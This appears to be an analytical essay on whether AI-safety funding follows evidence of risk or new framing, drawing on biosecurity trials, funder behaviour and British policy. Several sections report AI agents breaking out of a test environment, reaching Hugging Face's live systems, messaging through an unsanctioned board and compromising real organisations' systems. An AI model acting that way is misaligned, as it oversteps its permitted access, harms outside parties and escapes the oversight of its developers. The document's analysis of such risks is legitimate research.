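Biological weapons are a good case to trace because companies named them early and researchers have published many tests. The AI Safety Fund, which has raised over $10 million, started in late 2023, around the time companies began listing the danger in their safety frameworks. It later asked for biosecurity proposals, and four of its 11 latest projects are on biosecurity. More than 100 proposals competed for those 11 grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the fund.

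Test results have influenced at least one company's decisions. Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. The paper also notes that earlier studies of this kind were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

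Governments commissioned a series of expert reports after the Bletchley summit. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described "growing evidence" that AI lowers some barriers to making biological and chemical weapons, but called the real-world impact unclear. An October update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), called the evidence "limited and contested". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* again stressed uncertainty about how AI's knowledge affects the actual risk.

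If anything, the experts had therefore become more guarded, which is not what a runaway loop would produce. But they relied heavily on one test, in which a model outperformed 94% of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Both the October update and the 2026 report cite this test, so the two citations count as one piece of evidence.

The link from these reports to government budgets is the weakest. In 2025 the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* mentioned that AI tools could introduce new risks of misuse. A year later, in the foreword to the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, a minister promised faster work on defences against "AI-assisted biological threats". The language had become more definite, but the minister used COVID-19 to explain why the country must invest, and cited no trial of AI.

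Most of the money would also make sense without AI. The British government's largest biosecurity commitment that year was over £1.83 billion for a network of national centres, with more than half going to Weybridge, the main site of the country's animal health agency. Its October 2026 biosecurity package is more closely connected to AI but also covers natural diseases. Concern about AI may have helped secure some of this funding, but it clearly doesn't explain all of it.

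### What happened after a null result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do hands-on biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

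The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

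This result makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Too few people in either group succeeded for a precise comparison. A trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

These figures show roughly how much a reasonable official should have changed their mind. Suppose the official began by thinking it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it had no effect. A trial with no significant result happens 64% of the time in the first case and about 95% of the time in the second, so the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to

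$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.95} \approx 40\%$$

For a tripling, the same calculation gives a fall from 50% to 22%. Neither result is a reason to stop funding the subject, especially when the possible harm is a pandemic.

Attention didn't noticeably fall. Britain announced its biosecurity package eight months later. By September, Coefficient Giving had committed more than twice as much to biosecurity as in all of 2025. Researchers also kept working on how to measure the danger, for instance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

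Funders had good reasons to continue. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them would improve. Later models are stronger, and by September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its new model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

Funders could also point to a much more alarming study from the same month. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Answering a question about a laboratory procedure doesn't require the manual skill to carry it out, so the two studies measured different abilities. Participants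 in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The difference matters for the funding loop because computer tests cost far less than laboratory trials. If researchers can run many computer tests for the price of one trial, most of the published evidence will come from the method that tends to show larger effects, and a count of findings would exaggerate the danger even if every study were accurate.

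Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues found no significant effect, but both teams concluded that the field needs more tests like theirs. Scientists nearly always ask for more research, but a funder who agrees whatever the result cannot learn that a category deserves less money.

### An "epistemic community" with shared funders

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offered a sociological explanation of how such a loop might persist. They describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. As *Whose Safety?* summarises the argument, researchers in different parts of the field share a concern about catastrophic risk, use similar methods and depend on overlapping funders.

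*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a later paper on the same research, identifies four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities can reinforce one another. A forecast makes a danger seem urgent, a prize draws people into studying it, and career advisers help them find jobs at companies and policy organisations. If all these people share a mistaken assumption, it may go unnoticed.

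The effect should be stronger once funders build the field's boundaries into their programmes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that such boundaries affect whom the public and politicians treat as experts, and more so when journals, university departments and funding bodies adopt them. Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already hold the field's views. That would make it easier for the community's concerns to reach officials.

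Interpretability may be an example. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributed the surge to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so at least one of the network's funders has also paid for criticism of it.

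The biology trial also had close ties to the field. The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders paid for it, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI. An advisory board that included representatives of two funders authorised publication of a result well below what experts had forecast. This shows that shared funding needn't lead to alarming findings, though it doesn't rule out influence by the companies, which may welcome evidence that their products are less dangerous.

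Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disputes how uniform the community is. Its members come from different countries and professions and have different financial interests, and some build AI and could lose money from regulation. This answers the charge that members share a selfish motive better than it answers the argument about funding, because people in 20 countries can still depend on the same foundation.

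A more relevant objection comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), whose interviews with 17 AI safety experts found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The sample is small, but a field with real disagreements is more likely to contain someone who will fund or run the missing test.

AI ethics researchers also collaborate mostly within their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 68.2% of their collaborations were with other ethics specialists, compared with 73.5% within safety. If close collaboration sustains a loop between funding and evidence in one field, it could do so in the other.

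### Topics that came and went

Producing findings has not always kept a risk category in place. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion the year after it rated one of its models a "Medium" risk for it. Google DeepMind moved away from its most ambitious interpretability work after years of investment. The British government removed bias from its institute's remit while researchers were still publishing plenty of evidence of it.

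Some evidence for a risk category also comes from work outside it. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment after incidents during tests of cyber ability. Its staff found other worrying behaviour while monitoring their own use of a model. These discoveries depended partly on funding, since somebody had to pay for the tests and the monitoring. Companies are still more likely to find unexpected problems in areas close to those they examine.

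Emotional dependence on chatbots is a clearer exception. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on it up to March 2025, but families went to court over teenagers who had harmed themselves, and OpenAI now tests for it. The lawsuits brought in evidence from an area nobody was studying. Complaints can do this only when victims can recognise what harmed them. They can't provide early warning of a pandemic, and people may never trace a gradual concentration of power to AI.

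A new finding can also attract funding for more research on the same risk. The non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same content. According to Founders Pledge, Google built its own manipulation tests in response and reduced the model's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge later gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop more manipulation tests. The finding justified the grant, but the grant also makes the next finding more likely to be about manipulation than about another neglected risk.

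### How funders could test for a loop

A funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget for exploratory testing and divide it without regard to earlier findings. In the policing example, an officer who visited neighbourhoods at random would eventually learn their true crime rates. With a budget of £100 million, a 10% share split evenly across the 24 subdomains of the MIT list would give each about £417,000, roughly the cost of one AI Safety Fund project. One project per risk is too few for a reliable comparison, so the funder would have to continue for several years. If neglected risks then produced serious findings at a similar rate to well-funded ones, the original split would be hard to defend.

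For that comparison, testers would have to publish their costs and null results along with their discoveries. Reviewers who didn't know each risk's budget could grade how serious the findings were, so that many trivial findings wouldn't count for much.

Funders could also announce in advance what result would make them spend less. Before a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, a foundation might promise to move a tenth of its biology testing budget elsewhere if the plausible range excluded a doubling of success. That trial would not have led to the cut, because its range extended to 2.62. A larger trial of current models might lead to one, and the foundation's response would show whether evidence can reduce a category's funding as well as increase it.

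## Did money and attention follow new evidence of risk or new framing?

New evidence about AI probably moved more money than new framing did, although there is too little data to prove it. Renaming the British and American institutes in 2025 shifted little funding. Britain's clearest increase came in October 2026, 20 months after its institute was renamed but soon after AI companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real organisations' systems. But most of the increase went to biology and cyber defence, not to keeping AI under control.

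### Evidence, headlines and speeches arrive together

In 2026, new evidence, press coverage and speeches came within days of each other, so comparing dates does little to show which of them money and attention followed. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported in April that AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially more capable of cyber attack than any model it had tested before. On 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to business leaders, warned that AI was taking over attack work that used to need rare expertise. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar warning in the Financial Times.

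On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic recounts that they then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, adds that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

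Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In each case the task was an ordinary exercise in finding information that testers had hidden on another machine or network. In the same month, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. Andy Burnham also became prime minister that July.

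British spending rose after the evidence, the headlines and the change of prime minister, so a chart of it would not show which of the three, if any, caused the rise.

The incidents also show how hard it is to date evidence. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A researcher who dated them to April would wrongly conclude that funders had ignored them for three months. The relevant date is when funders could first have learned of them. Anthropic's search also shows that attention to one incident can lead to new evidence of others.

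### A regression that could separate the causes

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome while holding the others fixed. For one funder that divides its budget among several risk categories, it could take this form:

$$s_{ct} = \beta_1 F_{c,t-1} + \beta_2 R_{c,t-1} + \beta_3 T_{c,t-1} + \alpha_c + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

| Term | Meaning | Possible measure |
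|---|---|---|
| $s_{ct}$ | Allocation share of category $c$ in year $t$ | Percentage of the funder's new commitments |
| $F_{c,t-1}$ | Framing of the category in the previous year | Percentage of the funder's speeches and calls that present it as a security problem |
| $R_{c,t-1}$ | Estimated risk in the previous year | Experts' median probability of serious harm |
| $T_{c,t-1}$ | Tractability in the previous year | Experts' rating of what a fixed sum would achieve |
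| $\alpha_c$ | Category effect | Whatever stays the same about a category, such as the high cost of biology laboratories |
| $\gamma_t$ | Year effect | Whatever affects every category in a given year |
| $\varepsilon_{ct}$ | Everything else | – |

$\beta_1$ is the change in a category's share, in percentage points, when its framing score rises by one point and its risk and tractability stay the same. If framing drives budgets, $\beta_1$ should be clearly above zero. If officials respond only to evidence, $\beta_1$ should be close to zero and $\beta_2$ should be positive. The regression uses the previous year's values because a speech in March can't affect a budget passed in January.

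Using shares of one funder's budget removes the effect of changes in which funders have money. But shares always add up to 100%, so one category can gain only if another loses. If every danger became twice as alarming in the same year, the shares might not change. A researcher would have to compare amounts of money to find out whether fear raises total funding.

### Comparing a renamed funder with another

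A simpler design, called *difference-in-differences*, compares a funder that changed its vocabulary with one that didn't. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Share of budget spent on cyber risk | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder that adopts the word "security" in 2025 | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Funder that keeps the word "safety" | 10% | 15% | 25% |

Between 2024 and 2026 the renamed funder's share rose by 15 percentage points. Anyone who looked at that funder alone might credit the new name with all 15. But the other funder saw the same test results, kept its old name and still raised its share by 10 points. Subtracting one change from the other leaves

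$$(35 - 20) - (25 - 15) = 5 \text{ points}$$

as the estimated effect of the name.

This estimate assumes that the two funders' shares would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted a new name. That assumption is doubtful because between 2022 and 2024, before the renaming, the first funder's share grew by 5 points more than the second's. If the same difference would have occurred again without the new name, the name had no effect.

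### What would break these designs

With only four categories and four years, a researcher has 16 shares from which to estimate the regression's ten numbers: three coefficients, four category effects and three year effects. One unusual grant could change the answer. The comparison of funders also relies on few cases. Only two large government institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and both belonged to governments that had taken office within the previous year.

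Multi-year budgets make it hard to see when officials change their minds about risk. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists AISI's £240 million among allocations from a research budget that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If officials became much more worried in 2027, much of that spending would still follow the earlier plan. Counting only new commitments helps, but it leaves even fewer observations.

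Evidence of risk also affects framing. A minister may start saying "security" because secret tests have shown that a model can attack power stations. A researcher who can't see those results has to rely on a published survey to measure risk. The minister's speeches will then predict the budget better than the survey does, and the regression will overstate the speeches' effect because the tests caused both the speeches and the budget.

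It is also possible to understate the effect of evidence. If a minister adopts a slogan because of the evidence, and the Treasury provides money because of the slogan, then the evidence caused the spending. A regression that holds framing fixed would leave out this indirect effect. Funding can also affect risk estimates, since funders who pay for tests of one danger learn more about it.

### Dated estimates of risk

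The regression requires the same people to estimate the same risks year after year, but the available data is a collection of different measurements. One of the few that cover several years is in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives the success rate of models on tests of the abilities they would need in order to copy themselves. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports the view of an individual expert, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

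| Date | Source | Estimate or result |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2023 | Forecasting tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction this century: about 3% according to AI experts, 0.4% according to forecasters with strong records |
| 2023 to 2025 | AISI | Success on self-replication tests rises from 5% to 60% |
| Late 2025 | Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe by 2030: 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% from misalignment |
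| 2026 | Anthropic | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment goes from "very low" to "low" |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | More than a 10% chance that AI could threaten the species within ten years |

The difference between 0.4% and 10% mostly reflects who made the estimates, a group of forecasters versus one worried researcher, rather than a 25-fold rise in danger. The second figure also covers a shorter period, so joining the figures into a single trend line would be a mistake.

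Only AISI and Anthropic measured the same thing twice. AISI's 12-fold increase concerns what models can do when asked. The institute found no evidence that they try to copy themselves unprompted, so the probability of harm has not necessarily risen 12-fold. AISI's results also depend on companies' cooperation. AJ Bell cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the most capable models are missing, the test results could level off while the risk keeps growing.

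These sources contain less data on timelines. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than before, possibly within a few years, but it did not give the experts' old and new estimates.

### Measuring news by type of risk

A test also needs a measure of salience for each category, since a general rise in interest in AI can't explain why cyber defence gains relative to bias. For legislatures, the closest measure is the comparison by Migineishvili and colleagues, in which three of 18 state committees named weapons and cyberattacks and none named misalignment. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether salience changed.

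Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, shows how to build a daily series from newspapers. From 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published from 2016 to 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "threat" or "fear". The share of such articles in the newspaper rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, especially sharply after 2022.

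To sort the articles by type of risk, Shen used a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, and it produced 18 topics. Shen read 20 leading articles from each and dropped four topics in which fewer than five of the 20 discussed harm from AI. A language model then compared the vocabulary of the remaining 14 topics with the MIT list's definitions, and Shen split each topic's weight among the definitions it resembled more than chance would explain. Adding up the weights of each day's articles gives a daily series for each domain.

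Only four of the seven domains received any weight: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic harm. The domain that includes misalignment and dangerous capabilities received none, even though one article in Shen's sample has a headline about a "Godfather of AI" who fears human extinction. Shen sorted broad topics rather than single articles, so this method can miss a subject that reporters mention in stories about companies or politics.

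Shen then tested whether investors demand a higher return for owning shares that are sensitive to each kind of news. They did only for news about misinformation. Shares that reacted most favourably to unexpected increases in this news earned about 0.5% a month more than those that reacted least favourably, after adjusting for standard influences on returns. The result held in all 30 versions of the main regression and in the years before ChatGPT.

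Shen interprets this result as a response to policy uncertainty rather than fear of false information. The misinformation series comes from a single topic, which is only 36% about misinformation by Shen's own weights. The series peaked when reporters covered the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety promises. Shen concludes that this news probably signals clearer AI policy, and that investors want compensation for owning companies that do badly when policy is uncertain.

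For a study of public spending, that would make the misinformation series circular, because the study would use news about government action to predict government action. Share prices are also a poor substitute for expert estimates of risk. A pandemic started with a chatbot's help could kill millions even if the past ten years of stock returns showed no sign of that risk.

The method is still worth adapting. Someone could assign each article directly to one of the 24 subdomains, check a sample by hand, and divide each subdomain's count by the number of articles about AI instead of all articles. The last step matters because a newspaper that publishes ten times as much about AI will mention "AI" and "risk" together more often even if nobody has become more worried.

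Until someone builds such series, the best available method is to examine individual episodes and ask when the money moved, what reasons funders gave and what they paid for.

### The surge of 2023

The British institute grew out of a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". Surprise among the people who build a technology is informative, and it is the best argument that Britain was responding to new evidence of risk. Researchers moved at about the same time and did not need political persuasion. Safety's share of conference papers more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and Chinese output also grew quickly.

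The UK government gave more modest reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It argued that companies' own safety research had no common standard, that only governments could test for some national security risks, and that governments needed to understand AI better before regulating it. These are reasons to pay for research into how dangerous AI is, which a government can sensibly do without first deciding that AI has become more dangerous.

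The case that money followed framing rests on the £100 million for the original taskforce. Sunak came to present this as safety spending, although the taskforce may first have been meant to focus on public services. Sunak's own interest also mattered. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit, and another prime minister might have done less in response to the same warnings.

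New evidence about AI's abilities is a more likely cause of the overall surge than new framing (moderate confidence), because researchers in several countries shifted along with the politicians. This explanation is less certain for the British money. The warnings may have led to the institute's creation, but people count all £100 million as safety spending because of framing.

### The "security" renamings of 2025

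Peter Kyle's best argument for revising the assessment of risk was that AI abilities relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months. His statement to Parliament named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns.

But that evidence doesn't support choosing the word "security" over "safety". Models' scores on AISI's self-replication tests were rising over the same period, and those tests bear on loss of control, which most people would call a safety problem. Fraud and child abuse were serious, but Kyle gave no new estimate of how much AI had increased them. Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes soon after a change of government, and officials in both countries said what they wanted the new names to signal.

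Framing therefore explains the institutes' names (high confidence). It explains very little of the money, because neither institute's yearly funding clearly changed, and the British institute later opened its largest grant programme for research on misalignment. The British institute probably created its criminal misuse team and removed bias from its remit partly because of its name. Ministers' choices explain these smaller changes better than new evidence does (moderate confidence).

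### Philanthropy in 2025 and 2026, and the role of new wealth

Coefficient Giving attributed its growth first to better research opportunities and later to shorter timelines. The timing of its 2026 grants is also consistent with a response to the escaped agents, since it committed $352 million in August, the month after the disclosures. One large grant went to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. But Coefficient's AI commitments had already doubled in 2025, before anyone knew of these incidents, and large grants usually take more than a few weeks to prepare.

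There is some sign that funders are describing the work they support in new terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 grant in August for work on AI systems that improve themselves, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. Few funders had used "recursive self-improvement" as a heading before. But the grant is about 0.25% of what Coefficient committed that month, and it may simply reflect that companies had begun to automate AI research. Framing was probably not a main cause of the growth in philanthropy (moderate confidence).

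New wealth is a stronger alternative explanation. Donors who become richer may give more to everything without changing their view of any risk. Coefficient says it is also greatly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year, and concern about AI can't easily explain those increases.

The 2025 figures allow a rough split. Coefficient's total giving rose by a little over 50%. If its AI commitments had grown at the same rate, they would have gone from $168 million to about $252 million, an increase of $84 million. They actually rose by $183 million. So

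$$\frac{84}{183} \approx 46\%$$

of the increase matches the growth of the whole budget, and the other 54% came from giving AI a larger share.

This arithmetic split doesn't prove what caused the increase. AI accounted for roughly half of the growth in Coefficient's total, and Coefficient's donors may have raised the total because they were worried about AI. In that case, their wealth made the increase possible but didn't cause it.

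Wealth and risk are also hard to separate because progress in AI can increase both. When models improve, shares in AI companies become more valuable, and the people and foundations that own them have more to give. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, for example, depends on OpenAI's value, so its giving could rise along with the risk even if nobody there had changed their estimate of that risk.

Jaan Tallinn gave almost the same amount through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 as in 2025, although he could see the same evidence as everyone else. He may have given more through other routes, but his case shows that a new risk estimate doesn't automatically lead to a larger donation. A fuller test would compare donors whose fortunes depend on AI companies with donors who have similar beliefs but made their money elsewhere.

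Shorter AI timelines, better research opportunities and greater wealth are all consistent with the growth in philanthropy, and for now any estimate of how much each contributed deserves low confidence.

### Britain's October 2026 package

This case is unusual because the vocabulary stayed the same, so a new name can't explain why AISI received £120 million more. The evidence and the amount of attention had changed. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham's team. By September, Burnham had promised to put it at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies.

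Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the package with concern over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But the money doesn't closely match what had gone wrong in those incidents, which were failures of containment. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether developers could stop AI systems from bypassing controls, and whether voluntary promises were still enough. Yet in October most of the money went to biosecurity and cyber defence, and the rest to AISI, which covers control along with several other risks.

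The case that money followed new evidence of risk is strongest for cyber defence. The escaped agents had shown that they could break into real systems, so paying to protect such systems is a reasonable response. The government also had earlier evidence from AISI's findings about Mythos, which came out in April. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) reported that the NCSC had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the year before, and announced a £90 million investment. Ministers had therefore been moving towards cyber defence before the escapes became public.

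No comparable event explains the £165 million for biosecurity. The largest laboratory trial had found no significant benefit from AI for novices, although later models were more capable. The Cabinet Office said that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", but it devoted more of its announcement to how AI could detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered up to £200 million of support, which made this a good time to launch a laboratory even if the threat had not grown.

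The best evidence for framing is the heading "AI Security", under which HM Treasury put vaccines, software defences and tests of AI models. It justified them together as a condition for economic growth, and also promised to reduce dependence on other countries and support British companies. An official who wanted money for disease surveillance had a good reason to present it as AI security that autumn.

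New evidence was probably the main reason for the cyber funding (moderate confidence). It plausibly also explains AISI's £120 million, but with lower confidence, because the prime minister's growing interest would explain that funding too. For biosecurity, existing plans and the companies' offers look more important than new evidence or new framing (low confidence).

These findings may be reconcilable if the incidents made ministers willing to spend, and ministers then spent mostly on projects that departments had ready. A new vulnerability centre is easier to design in three months than a programme for controlling AI systems that nobody fully understands. If this explanation is right, evidence and attention affected how large the package was more than how it was divided among risks.

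### AISI's letter: a test now under way

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about the danger of losing control of AI. Their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), officially assessed a risk that had received no line of its own in the October package. Researchers can now track how the government responds.

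Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the following day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI might outgrow people's "ability to oversee and control" it if development continued as it was. They also reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. In another passage, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

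The warning became stronger as people repeated it. In the passages of the letter that Burnham read out, the directors called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement. Burnham then added, in his own words, that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", but the Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter. Anyone coding the article as an expert estimate would therefore record a firmer judgement than the directors expressed in those passages.

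The government has so far responded mainly with plans. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. The announcement also mentioned £500 million from the Budget for testing AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That Budget was already a month old, so the letter cannot have caused the spending, though it would appear to have done so in a dataset that used the date of the announcement.

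The explanations lead to different predictions for the next year or two:

| | Officials are responding to the evidence | The letter mainly changed the framing or salience |
|---|---|---|
| New money | Research on overseeing and controlling AI gains share | Cyber defence keeps most of it, or there is little new money |
| Existing programmes | Their projects change | The same projects acquire the label "human control" |
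| Other G20 governments | Some fund similar work under their own names for it | They sign a compact but don't change their budgets |
| After the headlines fade | Funding continues | Funding falls back |

AISI received 29% of the money in the October package, and misalignment's share was somewhere between zero and that figure. Until AISI publishes a breakdown, researchers can use the package as a baseline only for detecting a very large shift. AISI's grants are easier to observe. It had said that another programme like the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026, so a larger successor in 2027 would be a sign that the assessment had affected spending. The government's cyber action plan, due on 9 December, will be less informative because officials must have written most of it before the letter arrived.

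Even a large increase would leave some doubt about its cause. Burnham told the committee that his position also came from talks with AI companies and other leaders. His four principles for the G20 resembled those in a parliamentary report from two weeks earlier. A cyber attack had just disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry, and the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July.

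Comparing funding categories could remove some of this confusion. The attack on the ministry is a reason to spend more on cyber defence, while the letter is mainly a reason to spend more on control. If, after allowing for earlier trends, funding for control grows faster than funding for cyber defence, the letter or the evidence behind it becomes a more likely cause.

AISI also has an interest in the result, since a worried prime minister is more likely to fund it. That doesn't make its assessment wrong, but outsiders need a way to check it. The directors could put a probability on their warning, ask the same staff the same question every year, and publish the answers even when the estimates fall.
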